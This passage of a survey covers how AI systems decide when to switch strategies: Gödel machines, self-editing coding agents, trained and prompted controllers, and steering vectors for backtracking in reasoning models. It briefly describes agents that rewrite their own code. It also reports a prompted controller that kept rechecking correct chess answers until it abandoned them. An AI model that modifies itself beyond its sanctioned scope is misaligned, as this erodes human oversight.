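Another idea is to replace the separate levels with a single procedure that examines everything, including itself. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked this out in *Gödel Machines*, first published in 2003. A Gödel machine starts with one program that solves problems and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own software, whatever it knows about its environment, and a utility function. The proof searcher systematically goes through possible rewrites of the software, together with possible proofs that they would raise utility. When it finds a valid proof, the machine carries out the rewrite. A rewrite can change any part of the software, and Schmidhuber's 2007 paper *2006* points out that it may even destroy the proof searcher.

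Suppose the machine has 1,000 tasks left and each takes 10 seconds. A rewrite that takes 60 seconds to install would cut this to 4 seconds per task, saving 5,940 seconds in all. Before installing it, the machine must also prove that rewriting now is better than continuing to search, since the search might soon find a way to do each task in 1 second. Schmidhuber calls a rewrite that passes this test *globally optimal*, because the proof already accounts for the possibility of finding something better.

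A single comparison thus covers all the levels of the regress. It compares the value of changing now with the value of all further thinking about what to change. The definition of VOC is similar, since it assumes that the agent continues optimally after each computation.

The fourth step of the argument still applies to a self-referential machine. The machine starts with axioms, a method of searching for proofs, and a schedule that divides its time between searching and solving problems, none of which it chose. It can later replace the search method and the schedule, but it evaluates the first replacement using the original axioms and utility function. Even if none of the original code remains, every change would trace back to a standard that the machine never tested.

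The machine may also wait a long time for its first rewrite. A useful change may have no proof, or a proof that takes too long to find. In the meantime, the machine relies on its initial problem solver, which may be poor. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* argues that if there is no provably useful rewrite, humans will not find one either. That argument applies at most to changes that someone could prove useful. Engineers often make changes whose benefits they cannot prove, and then test them.

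### Agents that edit their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software. It picks an agent from the archive, has it edit its own code, and tests the new version on coding benchmarks. Because the archive also keeps versions that are not the best so far, the system can return to an earlier design and develop it in another direction. The best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

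This approach suits coding because editing an agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at the benchmark may also get better at improving itself. But an agent that gets better at another task, such as reviewing scientific papers, may be no better at rewriting its own code. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses this by combining a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent produces the next version of the whole program, including the next meta agent. The program improved at several kinds of task. It also developed better ways of producing new versions, such as keeping a lasting memory and tracking performance, and these helped in other kinds of task too.

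The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring an agent's whole line of descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can be a good starting point if its descendants do well, just as a computation with no immediate benefit can be worthwhile for what it leads to. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes MetaSkill-Evolve, in which a fast loop improves an agent's skills and a slow loop improves the "meta-skill" that governs the fast one.

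| System | What it can rewrite | Test for a new version | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All of its software | A proof that the rewrite raises utility | The hardware, and the axioms and utility function used to judge the first rewrite |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's own code | Scores on coding benchmarks | The language model, the benchmarks, and the rules for keeping and picking agents |
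| *Hyperagents* | The task agent and the meta agent | Scores on the chosen tasks | The language model, the tests, and in the main design the rules for picking agents |

*Hyperagents* lets the system rewrite its procedure for producing new versions, but not the tests that score them. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* points out that higher benchmark scores do not by themselves show that such agents are safe, or that they have improved at anything the benchmarks leave out. Benchmarks may leave out how well an agent switches strategies. If a benchmark counts solved problems and ignores the time they take, an agent that spends hours on a failing approach before changing to a better one will score as well as an agent that changes after a minute. The system could rewrite its improvement procedure many times without correcting this habit, because the habit would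 not lower its scores.

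## Controllers that learn when to switch

An agent can learn not to stay too long with a failing approach only if its feedback reflects the time it spent. People get such feedback constantly, because an hour spent on one problem is not available for the next. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning*, argue that people learn to predict how well each strategy would work on the problem in front of them, which is more useful than just remembering how well each has worked in the past.

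### How people learn to choose a strategy

On this account, a person learns two forecasts for each strategy: how good its result will be and how long it will take. Both depend on features of the problem. The value of using strategy *s* on problem *i* is then

V(*s*, *i*) = expected payoff of *s* on *i* − γ × expected time *s* takes on *i*

where γ is what a unit of the person's time is worth. The person favours the strategy with the highest value, and every use of a strategy supplies new data for its forecasts. This is the value of computation again, with whole strategies in place of single computations.

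In *Algorithm Selection by Rational Metareasoning as a Model of Human Strategy Selection*, Lieder and colleagues (2014) tested the idea with two ways of sorting a list. Cocktail sort runs back and forth along the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, so it is quick when the list is nearly sorted. Merge sort splits the list into pieces and merges them in order, which takes about the same time however jumbled the list is. Participants learned both methods and then chose between them.

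Suppose, using invented figures, that someone has learned that cocktail sort takes one second per card plus one second for each pair of cards in the wrong order, and that merge sort takes *n* log₂ *n* seconds for *n* cards. This person has practised only on eight cards and now gets 16. If five pairs are in the wrong order, cocktail sort should take 21 seconds and merge sort 64. If the list is completely reversed, all 120 pairs are in the wrong order, so cocktail sort should take 136 seconds, while merge sort still takes 64. A person who forecasts from the features of each list will therefore choose cocktail sort for the first and merge sort for the second, while a person who remembers only which method has been faster overall will use the same method for both.

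Participants quickly learned to adapt their choices to the problem. Their choices were consistent with the metareasoning model and inconsistent with earlier theories of strategy selection. Oh and Gobet report that the model also accounts for how people's choices change with learning and carry over to new problems in several kinds of decision task. These results don't show that people calculate V, because the experiments measure choices, and a habit that responds to the right features could produce the same ones.

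Larger simulations also use the model. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) simulates people trying to understand explanations of an AI system's decisions. Its controller chooses a reasoning strategy based on factors that include each strategy's average time, its success rate and how often the simulated person has used it. Raising γ makes the simulated person favour speed over a better decision.

### Arbitration between habit and planning

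The brain also has to decide whether to plan at all. In a standard experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and test whether it still presses the lever when no food arrives. The rat presses less if its training was moderate, but keeps pressing at nearly the old rate if its training was long.

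In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained this with two systems that each estimate the value of an action. The planning system looks ahead through a model of the task. It learns a lot from little experience, but each step of lookahead adds some error. The habit system stores one running value per action and adjusts it after each reward. That value is easy to look up, but it takes many trials to become accurate and stays high after the food loses its appeal. In their model, the system with the less uncertain estimate controls the action.

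For instance, if the uncertainty after *n* trials is 4 + 10/*n* for planning and 100/*n* for habit, planning has the lower uncertainty after 10 trials (5 against 10), but habit does after 50 (2 against 4.2). The switch from planning to habit comes between the 22nd and 23rd trials. It depends only on how reliable the two estimates seem, not on what planning would gain. A 2011 model by Mehdi Keramati, Amir Dezfouli and Payam Piray also calculates that gain, so the animal plans only when the information is worth more than the reward it could have earned in the same time.

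In either model, the overtrained rat keeps working for food it no longer wants. Someone who inferred its goal from this behaviour would be wrong, because the behaviour now depends on which system has control.

Callaway and colleagues cite evidence that people learn which mental operations to use partly by *model-free* learning, the kind that forms habits. An operation that has worked well becomes more likely to be used again, without any prediction of what it will do. The researchers took this as a hint that a machine could also learn to metareason, or choose how to think.

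### Estimating the value of a computation from features

An agent that thinks in many steps can rarely calculate VOC exactly, but Callaway and colleagues noticed that it is much easier to bound. If further computation never makes the decision worse on average, the benefit of starting to think lies between two bounds that a program can calculate quickly. The lower bound, VOI₁, is the gain from doing one computation and then deciding. The upper bound, the *value of perfect information* (VPI), is the gain from learning everything.

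The upper bound can be far too generous when there are many unknowns, so they added VPI_sub, the gain from learning everything relevant to what the computation is about. Their estimate mixes these features:

VOC ≈ *w*₁ · VOI₁ + *w*₂ · VPI + *w*₃ · VPI_sub − *w*₄ · cost

The first three weights sum to 1. The fourth is at least 1, since a first computation often leads to others that also take time.

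The earlier example with two hidden parts shows how this can correct short-sightedness. Option A is worth 12, B is the sum of two parts that are each worth 0 or 8, and revealing a part reduces the payoff by 0.5. Knowing one part alone cannot improve the choice, so VOI₁ is 0. Knowing both would be worth 1, so VPI and VPI_sub are both 1. With *w*₁ at 0 and *w*₄ at 1.5, the estimate is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, which equals the true VOC, so the agent reveals the first part. If that part is 8, the estimate for revealing the second is 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so the agent reveals it too. If the first part is 0, B can no longer beat A, the estimate is −0.75, and the agent stops and takes A. The agent therefore follows the best policy without working through its later steps.

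The program learns the weights by trial. It tries one set on many simulated decisions, records the average reward minus the penalty for thinking, and uses the results so far to choose the next set. In a test on choosing among two to five options, it reached 99.1% of the best possible performance after ten rounds of 1,000 decisions. Its average score was 0.654, compared with 0.60 for the myopic policy and 0.58 for a general-purpose neural network that had trained on more than 200,000 decisions. Hay and colleagues' blinkered policy did marginally better on this test, at 0.656, but Callaway and colleagues' method did better than an extended version of the blinkered policy on planning several steps ahead.

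The right weights depend on the penalty for each step of thinking. Callaway and colleagues compared the features with the exact VOC in the task of predicting whether something will go up or down. When the penalty was low, VPI got the most weight. When it was a hundred times higher, VOI₁ alone matched the exact value, presumably because the agent would stop after one step anyway. An agent that learned its weights in one setting can therefore switch at the wrong times in another.

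Calculating the features also takes time. In the tornado example, choosing which city to simulate next took one to three milliseconds, while each simulation took at least 15 minutes, so the overhead hardly mattered. A larger obstacle is that the method assumes an exact model of how each computation changes the agent's beliefs, and nobody has one for a language model halfway through a proof.

### MetaCtrl: a controller trained by reward

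Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, avoid the need for that model by training a controller on the text itself. The controller is a language model with 4 billion parameters. It supervises a separate reasoning model, the *reasoner*, whose parameters stay fixed. A problem goes through this cycle:

1. The reasoner writes until it reaches the end of a paragraph.
2. The controller reads the problem and the reasoning so far, and outputs one of four actions.
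3. A program adds the sentence that belongs to that action to the reasoner's text.
4. The reasoner continues from there, and the cycle repeats until it answers.

The action *continue* adds nothing. *Fast-think* adds a request to keep only the essential derivation, and *skip-think* adds a request to answer with minimal reasoning. *Stop-think* adds a statement that the reasoning is sufficient and a request to conclude, but it does not force the reasoner to stop.

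In one example, the reasoner had to compute *z* + 1/*z* + *z*² + 1/*z*² for a complex number *z* other than 1 with *z*⁵ = 1. On its own, it found the answer, −1, then derived it again several times by algebra, trigonometry and numerical checks, using 7,043 tokens in total. With the controller, it used 957. The controller selected continue four times, fast-think once, and stop-think once the answer had appeared.

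For training, the system attempts each problem eight times. Each attempt receives the reward

R = 1 + 0.5 × (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min) if the answer is correct

R = −1 if the answer is wrong

L is the number of tokens the reasoner wrote, and L_max and L_min are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct attempts at that problem. If all the correct attempts have the same length, the bonus is zero. Suppose three attempts are correct, with 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and five are wrong. The correct ones get 1.5, 1.25 and 1, the wrong ones get −1 each, and the average is about −0.16. Training then makes the controller's actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. With this method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), nobody has to label the right actions. But every action in an attempt gets the same credit, so it takes many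 attempts for training to separate the actions that mattered from the rest.

The reward favors brevity only among correct answers, but it can still trade accuracy for brevity. Suppose long attempts at a problem are always correct and short ones are correct 80% of the time. Each long attempt earns 1. A short attempt earns 1.5 if correct and −1 if wrong, so its average is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1, which is also 1. In this case, the reward gives the controller no reason to prefer the more reliable long attempts.

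Training on 7,500 mathematics problems mostly taught the controller to let the reasoner continue. On the hardest problems in one test, the untrained controller chose "fast-think" 87% of the time and "continue" less than 1% of the time. After training, it chose "continue" 77% of the time. It also learned to distinguish hard problems from easy ones, choosing "stop-think" three times as often on the easiest level as on the hardest.

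The table gives averages over four tests, three in mathematics and one in science. The controller had trained only with the first reasoner.

| Reasoner | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with MetaCtrl | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% | 59.0% | −47.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | −45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | −50.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | −53.7% |

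The savings in length carried over to every reasoner. The gains in accuracy are less certain, since the 32B model gained nothing and one test has only 30 problems, so two more correct answers raise its score by 6.7 points. Wen and colleagues also took many of their comparison figures from earlier papers, although they matched the settings. The length results are strong despite these doubts, and they also hold for writing code, which the controller never saw in training, and for a reasoner from a different model family. Even counting the controller's own running time, problems took between 50% and 73% less time with both models on one processor.

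The controller's timing matters as much as its set of actions. When it acted every 300 tokens instead of between paragraphs, the reasoning became longer than with no controller. When it acted at words that mark a transition, the reasoning became much shorter, but accuracy on one set of competition problems dropped from 73.5% to 47.7%. Adding a fifth action, a request for a check, reduced accuracy and savings.

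MetaCtrl learned when a reasoner should economize and when it should finish. None of the four actions suggests another method, so any change of method still has to come from the reasoner.

### Google's metacontroller: a gate learned from prediction

A controller can also learn when to switch without any reward, by learning to predict agents that already switch well. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) did this in two simulated worlds in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. In one, an agent must visit coloured cells on a grid in a set order. In the other, a four-legged robot does the same by controlling its eight joints. Each *subgoal* is to reach the next colour, or the next pair of colours in the grid world.

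They first trained a model to predict the next action of expert agents from what those agents had seen. The data contained no rewards or subgoal labels, but they could still identify the expert's current subgoal by applying a simple statistical test to the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it passes from layer to layer. The model had to represent the subgoal in some form because knowing where an agent is heading helps predict its next action.

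They then froze this model and attached a second network, the *metacontroller*, halfway through its layers. At each moment the metacontroller holds a short code *z*, and turns it into an adjustment to the model's activity. With the right code, the frozen model behaves like an agent heading for one particular subgoal. The metacontroller works in three steps:

1. It proposes a new code, z̃ₜ.
2. A gate outputs a number βₜ between 0 and 1.
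3. The code in use becomes a mixture of the proposed code and the old one.

The gate equation is

*z*ₜ = βₜ · z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) · *z*ₜ₋₁

If one component of the old code is 2 and its proposed new value is −1, a gate value of 0.05 gives 1.85, which barely changes the behaviour, and a gate value of 0.95 gives −0.85, which is nearly a complete switch.

In training, the metacontroller minimizes its error in predicting the experts' actions plus a penalty on the information in its proposals. The proposals may draw on the whole recording, including what the expert did later, but the gate receives only the past, so that it can still work when there is no recording. The penalty favors holding a code for a long time, because every informative proposal adds to the penalty and keeping an old code adds nothing. A new proposal is therefore worthwhile only when the old code has stopped predicting well, which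 happens when the expert turns to its next subgoal.

The gate learned to stay near 0 and jump to almost 1 when the experts changed subgoals, although no term in the training objective rewarded values near 0 or 1. The jumps matched the true subgoal changes almost perfectly. This behavior depended on freezing the first model. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together, the gate usually opened once at the start and never again.

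The researchers introduced rewards only after the gate had learned from prediction. They gave the system longer tasks, with subgoals in orders that had never occurred in the recordings, and rewarded it only for completing the whole sequence. A new network learned from these rewards which code to switch to, while the gate kept its earlier settings and still determined when to switch.

This made the tasks learnable. The original model, which chose one small action at a time, completed a task about once in a million attempts, so it had almost nothing to learn from. The longest grid task has six subgoals in a row, drawn from four kinds. If each code led reliably to one kind of subgoal, random choices would succeed once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts. In the experiments, the system with the learned gate reached a high success rate, while none of the alternatives did within a million episodes. One alternative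 had to switch at every step, both while it learned its codes and afterwards. It succeeded fairly often at first but could not learn a better policy from its successes, because it made so many choices in each run that the reward gave little information about any one of them.

The codes were less reliable than the gate. Forcing the robot to switch to the code for "go to blue" partway through a run raised its chance of reaching blue only from 23% to 36%. Kobayashi and colleagues also caution that their worlds are simple.

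A more basic limit is that the experts in the recordings were nearly optimal and rarely turned back from one colour to head for another. Most of their switches came after reaching a subgoal, so the gate learned when a subgoal is finished but had little chance to learn when to give one up, which is the harder question for a mathematician with a doubtful proof. A gate trained on experts who gave up too late would presumably learn to do the same.

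### Meta's controller: a prompt given to a general model

The third design involves no training at all. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, wrote instructions that turn a general language model into a controller for long tasks. Other copies of the model, the *workers*, do the work. They may write proofs, for example, or inspect files and run programs. The controller never solves the task directly and can submit only an answer that a worker has produced. It repeats four stages:

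1. *Assess.* The controller reads the workers' new results and rewrites a short account of where the task stands.
2. *Propose.* It lists several things the workers could do next. The instructions at this stage do not give the remaining budget, so that expensive ideas still get onto the list.
3. *Evaluate.* It compares the proposals with the remaining budget and picks one.
4. *Dispatch.* It writes the workers' instructions and selects the earlier results they will see, or it stops and submits an answer.

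Suppose a proof looks sound except for one unverified lemma. Assess records the gap. Propose might list checking the lemma, reviewing the main argument and starting a different proof. Evaluate would probably pick the check, since the whole proof depends on the lemma, and Dispatch then sends a worker the lemma and any earlier criticism of it. If the check fails, Evaluate may favour a different proof in the next cycle. Evaluate judges in words what each option is worth, without a formula for VOC or a learned estimate of it.

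Dahal and colleagues compared this controller with a *direct control* agent that has the same workers and actions but chooses each action in a single call, using the full history of the run. Both agents were limited to 100 model calls per problem on three reasoning tests and 1,200 on ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and observable behaviour. The controller's own calls counted towards these limits. The table gives scores in percent, with direct control first and staged control second.

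| Model | Advanced olympiad proofs | ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | LongCoT-mini (long chains of reasoning) | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 → 91.3 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 53.5 → 62.7 | 46.9 → 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 63.7 → 71.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.0 → 80.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 | 65.3 → 66.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

Staged control scored higher in all 12 comparisons, though several differences are small and the proof test has only 30 problems. On ProgramBench it also beat the commercial coding agents built around the same models, scoring 71.5% against 58.0% for Codex and 67.2% against 65.5% for Claude Code.

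The two agents had equal budgets, but on ProgramBench direct control with GPT-5.5 stopped after about 18% of its 1,200 calls, while staged control used about 90% or more with every model. So the largest gain on that test came with roughly five times as many calls. The result is still partly fair, because direct control could have continued but stopped too soon, and when to stop is one of the decisions being tested. Some of the difference may come from the instructions for the Assess stage, which tell the controller to continue by default and to recommend stopping only if it would stake the whole run on an answer.

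However, persistence alone is not enough. With Opus 4.8, direct control increased its calls from 376 to 768 as its budget grew, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%. Staged control also built more on its earlier results. When Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on proofs, the number of worker results roughly doubled, while the number of times one result was used in another grew about tenfold.

At small budgets, the extra deliberation lowered scores. With Opus 4.8 and 400 calls on ProgramBench, staged control scored 56.6% and direct control 62.7%. Staged control was also slightly behind with GPT-5.5 at that budget. Each cycle uses calls on four stages before any worker starts, and a short run ends before better choices can make up for those calls. The controller goes through all four stages whatever the budget, whereas one that applied the theory of the value of computation to itself would skip most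 of them when the budget is small.

More control can also lead a system to abandon a correct answer. A run succeeds only if some worker finds a correct answer and the controller then submits it. The controller was often good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one correct and one incorrect proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro, its verdicts ranked the correct one higher 88% of the time, compared with 55% for the workers' own confidence, which is close to chance. But on chess problems, staged control did worse than direct control. In the runs that Dahal and colleagues sampled, it tended to keep checking correct answers until it abandoned them, much as an overcautious agent reconsiders a good plan.

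The two agents differ in their stages, their memory and the length of the history they read, so the comparison cannot show which difference helped. History length may be one cause, because direct control's history grew to more than a million characters in some runs, and models have trouble finding relevant information in texts that long.

### What sets a controller's behaviour

The three designs can be compared by what would have to change for each to switch at different times. For MetaCtrl, it is the reward. When Wen and colleagues raised the bonus for brevity from 0.5 to 1, a newly trained controller shortened the reasoning on competition problems by 72% instead of 58%. Accuracy fell from 74.7% to 59.0%, well below the 73.5% that the reasoner achieved alone. The reasoner and the problems were the same, so the larger bonus caused the difference. Whether such a bonus can give a controller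 a goal of its own is a separate question.

Google's gate learned when to switch from the recordings. No reward shaped its timing, and a later reward could not correct it because the researchers kept the gate fixed. Learning by prediction gives feedback at every step, whereas a reward for finishing may come once in a million attempts. But the gate also copies the timing of whoever made the recordings, good or bad. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the metacontroller learned its codes best from clean, nearly optimal recordings, which would be hard to collect for tasks that no one yet performs well.

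Anyone who can write could change Meta's controller by editing its instructions, though instructions may have much less effect than their author expects. Wen and colleagues gave five general models, all far more capable than their own controller, the same four actions and told them to put a correct answer first and then the shortest sufficient reasoning, the same order of priorities. All five lowered the reasoner's accuracy on the competition problems, to between 48.8% and 68.7%. Several kept shortening the reasoning on hard problems, as MetaCtrl's controller did before training. Four of the five raised accuracy on science questions, so the instructions alone did not cause the drop on the competition problems.

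The success of Meta's prompted controller may not contradict this, because the two tasks differ. Wen and colleagues' models had to reply with a single line and no explanation, while Dahal and colleagues' controller could reread earlier work and spend several calls on a decision. That controller was also tested against another prompted agent, and nobody has yet compared it with a controller trained for the same task.

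Much of a prompted controller's behaviour also depends on the model. Under nearly identical instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro made little use of the controller's memory, while Opus 4.8 filled it with notes it never reread. Gemini gained the most on the reasoning tests, and GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench. Replacing the model can therefore change when such an agent switches strategy, even if its instructions stay the same.

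## Switching inside a single reasoning model

A reasoning model can also change its approach without a separate controller. It may write several lines of algebra, then "Wait", and start again with coordinates. Whatever determines the switch must therefore be in the network that writes the text.

Researchers look for the decision to change strategy in the model's *activations*, the numbers it passes from layer to layer. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that learns to represent each activation as a mix of a few recurring patterns, which people can then try to label.

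### A direction for backtracking

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared five reasoning models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks. The reasoning models were *distilled*, meaning they had learned to imitate the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They wrote about twice as many sentences per answer as the ordinary models, and a larger share of those sentences showed *backtracking*, where a model abandons its current approach and tries another.

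The steering vector for backtracking was the average activation around the points where a model backtracked, minus the average over all the text. If an activation had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 1) at those points and (2, 1) overall, the vector would be (3, 0). Adding the vector made the distilled models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested whether this direction existed before the model learned to reason at length. They ran the same reasoning texts through a distilled model with 8 billion parameters and its *base model*, the version before reasoning training, and calculated a vector from each. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The base model's vector made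 the distilled model backtrack about as well as the distilled model's own vector, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. So the base model already represented something that the distilled model uses as a cue for backtracking, and training apparently connected that cue to the behaviour.

The vectors worked best when they came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the switch, usually near the start of the previous sentence. The switch is therefore under way before the word "Wait" appears. The base model's vector did not directly raise the probability of words like "wait" and "but", which suggests it represents something more abstract.

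This direction alone does not explain backtracking. It was present through much of the text, including places where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Even adding random noise to the activations made the model write "Wait" more often. Ward and colleagues suspect that several cues combine to trigger a switch, and they tested only one distilled model.

### Confidence as a cue

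Confidence may be one of the cues. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) interrupted three reasoning models whenever they proposed an answer and had them rate their confidence in it from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activations at low ratings from those at high ratings to get a confidence direction. In one of the models, Olmo 3, strengthening this direction after a proposed answer lowered the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or something similar by 22 percentage points, while reversing it raised the probability by 36 points.

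For comparison, a second direction was calculated from the difference between final answers and answers the model later reconsidered. It affected backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did, but had much less effect on the confidence ratings. Steering Olmo 3 back and forth along it moved the ratings by 1.1 points, compared with 4.7 for the confidence direction. So confidence affects the tendency to backtrack, with little effect in the other direction. This resembles Nelson and Narens's scheme, in which monitoring informs control.

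Confidence is probably only part of the cause, since the correlation between a model's rating and whether it stopped there was 0.15. Most of these decisions were also about whether to recheck an answer rather than change method. In 84% to 89% of runs, the model proposed the same answer about five to nine times and never a different one. Strengthening the confidence direction partway through a run removed about four of these proposals and 1,300 tokens, with little loss of accuracy.

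### A hybrid of two models

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the broader idea that a base model already has the methods and training teaches it when to use them. They used a sparse autoencoder to sort a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, then made a steering vector for each category in the base model. These covered reasoning steps in general, of which backtracking is only one kind. A hybrid of the two models then wrote answers as follows:

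1. Both models predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the sparse autoencoder reads the trained model's activations and picks a category.
4. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

The table gives results for three models trained from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers for the base model, the hybrid and the trained model, in that order.

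| Trained model | Training | School arithmetic | Competition mathematics | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5 → 95.5 → 97.2 | 61.1 → 81.8 → 95.8 | about 12% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 69.4 → 78.4 → 97.6 | 61.0 → 66.4 → 97.5 | about 23% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 69.7 → 77.9 → 97.9 | 60.9 → 66.3 → 98.3 | 22–29% |

Across four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap between base and trained model while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report that the hybrids recovered 11% of the gap, although their results on all three tests average closer to 8%. They explain the difference by saying that reinforcement learning strengthens what the model already does in its own attempts, whereas distillation makes it copy a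 teacher that may use methods the model lacks. They acknowledge that their vectors might also be worse at capturing what distilled models learn.

The choice of category and the timing both mattered. In two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the full hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap. With randomly chosen categories it recovered 20% to 28%. With steering at random positions, the larger hybrid recovered 28% and the smaller one did worse than its base model.

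However, the hybrid still runs the entire trained model at every token, and its timing depends on what that model predicts. Suppose the base model is about to write that 7 × 8 is 54, while the trained model predicts 56. The hybrid steers at that point because the two disagree, so the timing comes from the trained model's knowledge of arithmetic, not from a general sense of when to check. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors, applied occasionally, cannot supply correct answers. That seems right, but the trained model can still mark where the base model is going wrong.

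The experiment therefore shows that a base model can do much of the reasoning if something prompts it at the right moments. It does not show that the trained model contains a small switch that could be detached and used elsewhere, as Wen and colleagues did with MetaCtrl's controller. A small classifier that recovered as much of the gap by reading only the base model's activations would be better evidence for such a switch.

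### Whether a change of approach helps

If training taught models when to change approach, the changes should tend to improve their answers. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for this in more than a million reasoning texts. They trained small models by reinforcement learning on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and had GPT-4o label the texts in which the model changed strategy partway through. GPT-4o found these changes in about 6% of texts, and they did not become more frequent or more helpful as training went on.

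In the smallest model, answers with a shift were correct 2.6% of the time, and answers without one were correct 16.4% of the time. Much of this difference comes from pooling the three tasks, because the model shifted most often on the sliding-block puzzles, which it almost never solved with or without a shift.

| Task | Texts with a shift | Correct without a shift | Correct with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
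| Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Sliding-block puzzles | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some mathematics problems are also harder than others. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the gap in mathematics shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8, and the apparent benefit in crosswords was no longer statistically significant. The remaining 8 points do not show that shifts do harm, because a model may change approach when an attempt is already going badly, just as people who see a doctor are on average sicker than people who do not.

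An intervention by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro gives better evidence. They prompted the model to reconsider each question and answer it again, which raised its accuracy in mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. The gains were larger where the model had been uncertain about its next words. Accuracy improved little on crosswords and hardly at all on the puzzles. The second attempt also gave the model more computation, so the prompt to reconsider may not account for the whole gain. Still, reconsidering can clearly help these models, and the shifts they made on their own did not reliably occur where reconsidering would have helped.

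Larger models seem to have a similar problem. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined the reflections that eight reasoning models wrote after their first candidate answer. Most reflections confirmed that answer, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, although there is usually less to gain from further thought on an easy problem.

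Shifts looked more useful in a model that reasons without writing. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it answers, and read off its preferred answer after each pass. On 32% of 260 multiple-choice questions, the model settled on one answer and later moved to another. Its accuracy was 34% higher on those questions than on the rest. When asked how to classify starfish, it first favoured "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm". In 72% of reversals, the answer it dropped was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. This is one small model on a short test, and the accuracy comparison is again between different questions. But the study shows that a model can change its answer without writing "Wait", so counts of such words may miss some switches.

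### Switching too often

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) introduced the term *underthinking* for when a model abandons promising approaches too early. The models studied, including DeepSeek-R1, switched approach about five times as often in wrong answers as in right ones. In one example, a model began with a workable approach in its first 411 tokens, tried 24 other approaches, and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens.

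Wang and colleagues report that over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one approach that could have led to the right answer. This figure may be too high, because the language models that judged the approaches knew the correct answer and, in a check, accepted 18% of the wrong approaches. If such errors were independent, the judges would have an 87% chance of accepting at least one approach in a response with ten wrong ones. Errors on the same problem are probably correlated, which would lower that chance.

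Difficulty could also explain part of the pattern, because hard problems lead to more errors and more switches. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found that hasty switches became more common as problems got harder. To find out whether switching itself lowers accuracy, researchers have to change how often a model switches and measure the effect.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, compared several ways of doing this. One method nearly bans words such as "wait". Another, which Wang and colleagues designed, makes switching words less likely for a while after each new approach begins. Peng and colleagues' own method trains the model in three steps:

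1. Find the points where the model leaves one approach for another.
2. Have the model continue from the abandoned approach with switching words suppressed, and keep the cases where it reaches the correct answer.
3. Train the model to prefer that continuation to what it originally wrote after switching.

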